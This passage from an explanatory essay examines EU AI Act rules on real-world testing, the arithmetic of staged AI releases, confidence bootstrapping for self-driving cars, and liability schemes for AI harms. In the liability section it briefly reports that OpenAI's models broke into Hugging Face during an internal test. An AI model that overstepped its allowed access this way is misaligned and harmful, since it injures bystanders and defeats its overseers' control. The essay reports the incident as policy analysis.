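EU law requires consent for some tests of AI systems, but not for the releases that follow them. *Article 60* of the EU AI Act covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. It originally applied to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended it to AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts. The new testing provisions have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

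Before such a test, the developer must submit a plan to the national authority that supervises the market. The plan describes the test's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law prohibits tacit approval. A test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority.

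Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires participants to give informed consent before taking part in a test. The developer has to explain the test's purpose, conditions and expected length, and any inconvenience it may cause. Participants can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. The developer must also tell them how to ask for the AI's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. Article 60 makes an exception to the consent rule for law enforcement.

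The amendment also added the EU AI Act's Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. The developer and the authority must agree on the plan for these tests, so the authority's silence does not count as agreement.

These rules protect participants better than bystanders. The Act defines a subject of a test as a person who participates in it. That clearly includes a job applicant whom an AI system ranks, but it may not include a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car, so the pedestrian may have no right to refuse.

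The consent rules also apply only before the system goes on the market. Afterwards, a developer can learn from millions of users without asking for this kind of consent. The Act sets other duties for high-risk systems in use, but an amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed its high-risk obligations. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Until then, people in a small trial may have stronger rights than the much larger number who use the finished product.

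### What staged release changes

A *staged release* lets a system reach more users or tasks step by step, with a decision between steps. How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly the developer can notice failures and respond. Let *r* be the failure rate, *N* the number of uses a day, *a* the number of failures that sets off an alarm, and *d* the number of days the developer then needs to stop the failures. On average, the alarm takes *a*/(*rN*) days, and the total number of failures is

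*a* + *rNd*

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses, the alarm goes off after five failures and the response takes three days:

| Uses a day | Days until the alarm | Failures before the alarm | Failures during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 5 | 0.3 | about 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

The small stage prevents almost all the harm that would occur while the developer responds to a problem. The developer still learns of the problem only after five failures, which take 100 times as long to occur as they would at a million uses a day. If the system turns out to be safe, everyone outside the stage has gone without it during that time.

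A developer in a hurry can lose even this advantage. If it ends the small stage after 30 days, it will have seen three failures on average, and there is an 82 percent chance that the alarm has not gone off. In that case, it would expand to a million uses a day with the fault still in place. The small stage would have to last about 92 days to have a 95 percent chance of reaching the five failures that set off the alarm.

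Unnoticed failures make the problem worse. If people recognise only one failure in ten, the alarm goes off after 50 real failures instead of five. The total is then 80 failures at a million uses a day and about 50 at 10,000 a day, where the alarm would take 500 days to go off. Better detection would therefore prevent more harm in the small stage than making that stage even smaller. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, an alarm triggered by failures comes too late at any scale.

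Small stages also let a developer choose whom to expose, an advantage that the arithmetic leaves out. The developer can explain the risks to 10,000 volunteers, ask for their consent and exclude vulnerable people, but it can hardly do this for everyone who uses a public chatbot. Bystanders remain exposed even in a small stage, because nobody can ask every company that an agent might attack for consent in advance.

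#### How developers decide on the next stage

The outside partners in Anthropic's staged release of its Mythos models had agreed to take part and could use the model for their own cyber defence, so the people who took the early risk also benefited early. Anthropic based its decisions to expand the release mainly on the model's abilities and safeguards.

OpenAI paused internal access to its model for long tasks because of failures, and treated better results from new safeguards as a reason to resume. In Waymo's case, a regulator decided to stop freeway service.

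These are sensible grounds for a decision, but most leave a lot to the developer's judgement when it wants to expand. A developer could instead announce before each stage how much use the stage will cover, how many confirmed failures of each kind will stop it, and who decides. Outsiders could then check whether the developer kept to its rule.

### Confidence bootstrapping

The size of each stage can also depend on the record so far, as in the confidence bootstrapping mentioned earlier. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how large the next stage can be. They estimate how likely a self-driving car is to complete a limited amount of further driving without an accident caused by its own design, because showing that it is safe for its whole life would take far too much driving.

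The assessor starts with a single belief, the probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause such an accident. *P* has to come from earlier evidence, such as verification of a simple safety monitor. The assessor assumes nothing about how often a faulty system would fail.

Suppose the system has operated without an accident, and the next stage will involve *k* times as much operation as all the stages so far. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have produced this clean record. The chance of getting through the next stage without an accident is then

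[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1 + *k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. A system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that rarely fails would probably get through the next stage too, so the worst case lies between them. With *P* at 90 percent and *k* at 5, the worst value of *x* is about 0.69, and the assessor can be 94 percent confident that the next stage will pass without an accident.

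The calculation shows how much of the confidence comes from the record and how much from earlier evidence. To be 95 percent confident about a stage one fifth as large as everything before it, an assessor needs a *P* of 50 percent. The required *P* rises to 82 percent for a stage of equal size, 92 percent for a stage five times as large, and about 95 percent for a stage 100 times as large. A developer that wants to expand a hundredfold in one step therefore relies almost entirely on what it believed before release.

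Expanding the fleet also uses up the permitted operation faster. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate in a restricted area for 24 months without an accident, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. With *P* at 92 percent, this supports 95 percent confidence for another 600 vehicle-months. That would last five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if the operator adds ten vehicles a month. If the operator adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, it lasts more than 15 months. A regulator could use such figures to limit how fast a fleet grows.

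#### Who takes the first step

With *P* at 92 percent, the method can guarantee only 92 percent confidence that the first stage will pass without an accident, however small that stage is, because there is no earlier record to rely on. The people near the first few vehicles could therefore face an 8 percent chance that one of the vehicles has an accident. The operator reduces this chance to 5 percent or less before exposing anyone else, so later users benefit from the risk that the first group took.

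In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argues that road users face undue risk when safety arguments start from accident-free testing or from the claim that a system is "probably perfect", and when updates are released in phases. The slides for the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that "safety testing" without a driver is itself unsafe. Koopman would instead build up the safety case and use it to decide how much driving to allow.

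The objection is sound against a company that starts with little evidence and counts on luck, like the one in Koopman's thought experiment. It is weaker against Bishop and colleagues, who require strong evidence before the first stage and say that their method cannot create evidence "out of thin air". But they leave it to others to show what would justify a *P* of 92 percent. They do not expect anyone to have much confidence that the software is free of faults in cars that rely on machine learning on public roads. They suggest using confidence that the accident rate is very low instead, which supports predictions only for short periods at first.

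The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single accident ends all confidence in the system because it proves that the system has a fault. These conditions suit a truck in a mine better than a language model. A chatbot's developer could apply the method to a severe type of failure that has never occurred, but the developer would have to show that each update left the model no more likely to fail in that way.

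### Returning the cost to the developer

If a developer has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to test more before release and to expand more slowly. Governments can arrange this in several ways:

| Method | What an injured person has to show | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | The system caused the harm, and the developer was negligent or broke a legal duty | Developer | Fault is hard to prove when nobody can explain the model's output |
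| Strict liability | The system caused the harm | Developer | The cause may stay hidden, or the developer may be unable to pay |
| Compulsory insurance | The same as under the liability rule it supports | Insurer, from developers' premiums | Insurers have little data on new systems |
| Public no-fault compensation | The case meets the scheme's criteria | Public fund | Developers may become less careful |
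| Required withdrawal | Nothing | Developer, through lost revenue | People already harmed receive nothing |

*Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran, 2025) examines liability in *regulatory sandboxes*, schemes in which companies test new products under official supervision while the state relaxes some rules. Most sandboxes leave companies liable for harm to third parties. But under fault-based liability, an injured person often proves fault by showing that the company broke a rule, and the sandbox may have suspended that rule. Someone harmed by a product in a sandbox can therefore have a weaker claim than someone harmed by an ordinary product.

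Strict liability removes that obstacle, but claimants must still prove what caused the harm. In the earlier invented example, investigators linked only 2.4 percent of a chatbot's failures to the system. If all failures do equal harm, the people harmed would bear more than 97 percent of the cost even if the developer paid in full for the linked failures. Courts would have to award about 42 times the harm in each proven case to make the developer bear the whole cost. Better logs and incident reports would shift more of the cost to the developer than a stricter liability rule alone.

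In the US, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would help bystanders like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into during an internal test, though how much depends partly on whether the injured party must also prove negligence. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

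Liability does little if the developer cannot pay. The company in Koopman's thought experiment would probably go bankrupt long before it paid a victim $6 billion. Compulsory insurance ensures that some money is available, and its premiums can reflect uncertainty about a system before anyone gets hurt. Bishop and colleagues suggest that insurers could set premiums using short-term predictions like theirs.

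Suppose an accident would cost $50 million and end the operation, and *P* is 92 percent. In the first year, the worst-case chance of an accident is 8 percent, so the insurer would need up to $4 million to cover the risk. After a year without an accident, the worst-case chance for a second year of the same size falls to about 2.1 percent, which would cost about $1 million to cover. If the developer expanded tenfold in the second year, the worst-case chance would be about 5.8 percent, and covering it would cost about $2.9 million. The developer would therefore pay more to grow quickly, and could lower its premium with better evidence before release. Insurers can set premiums this way only if they can check that evidence, and no ordinary policy could cover a catastrophe that costs more than the insurer owns.

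Tran proposes that the state pay compensation without requiring proof of fault, as some countries do for vaccine injuries. Tran argues that the state shares responsibility for the harm because it approves and supervises the experiment. Injured people would not have to show how an opaque model reached its decision, and small companies could take part without risking ruin. This is fair to the people harmed, but if taxpayers fund the scheme, the developer benefits from what it learns while the public pays the compensation. A levy on developers that rises with the amount of use and the number of confirmed failures would partly correct this.

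Requiring a developer to withdraw a system limits future harm but does not compensate people for past harm. California's freeway ban on Waymo worked this way, as do recalls of dangerous products. In the staged-release example, with a million uses a day, an order prevents ten failures for each day sooner that it makes the developer respond. It does not affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It also gives developers a reason to hide failures, because reporting them could lead to the product's withdrawal, so regulators would need to penalise concealment more heavily than the failures.
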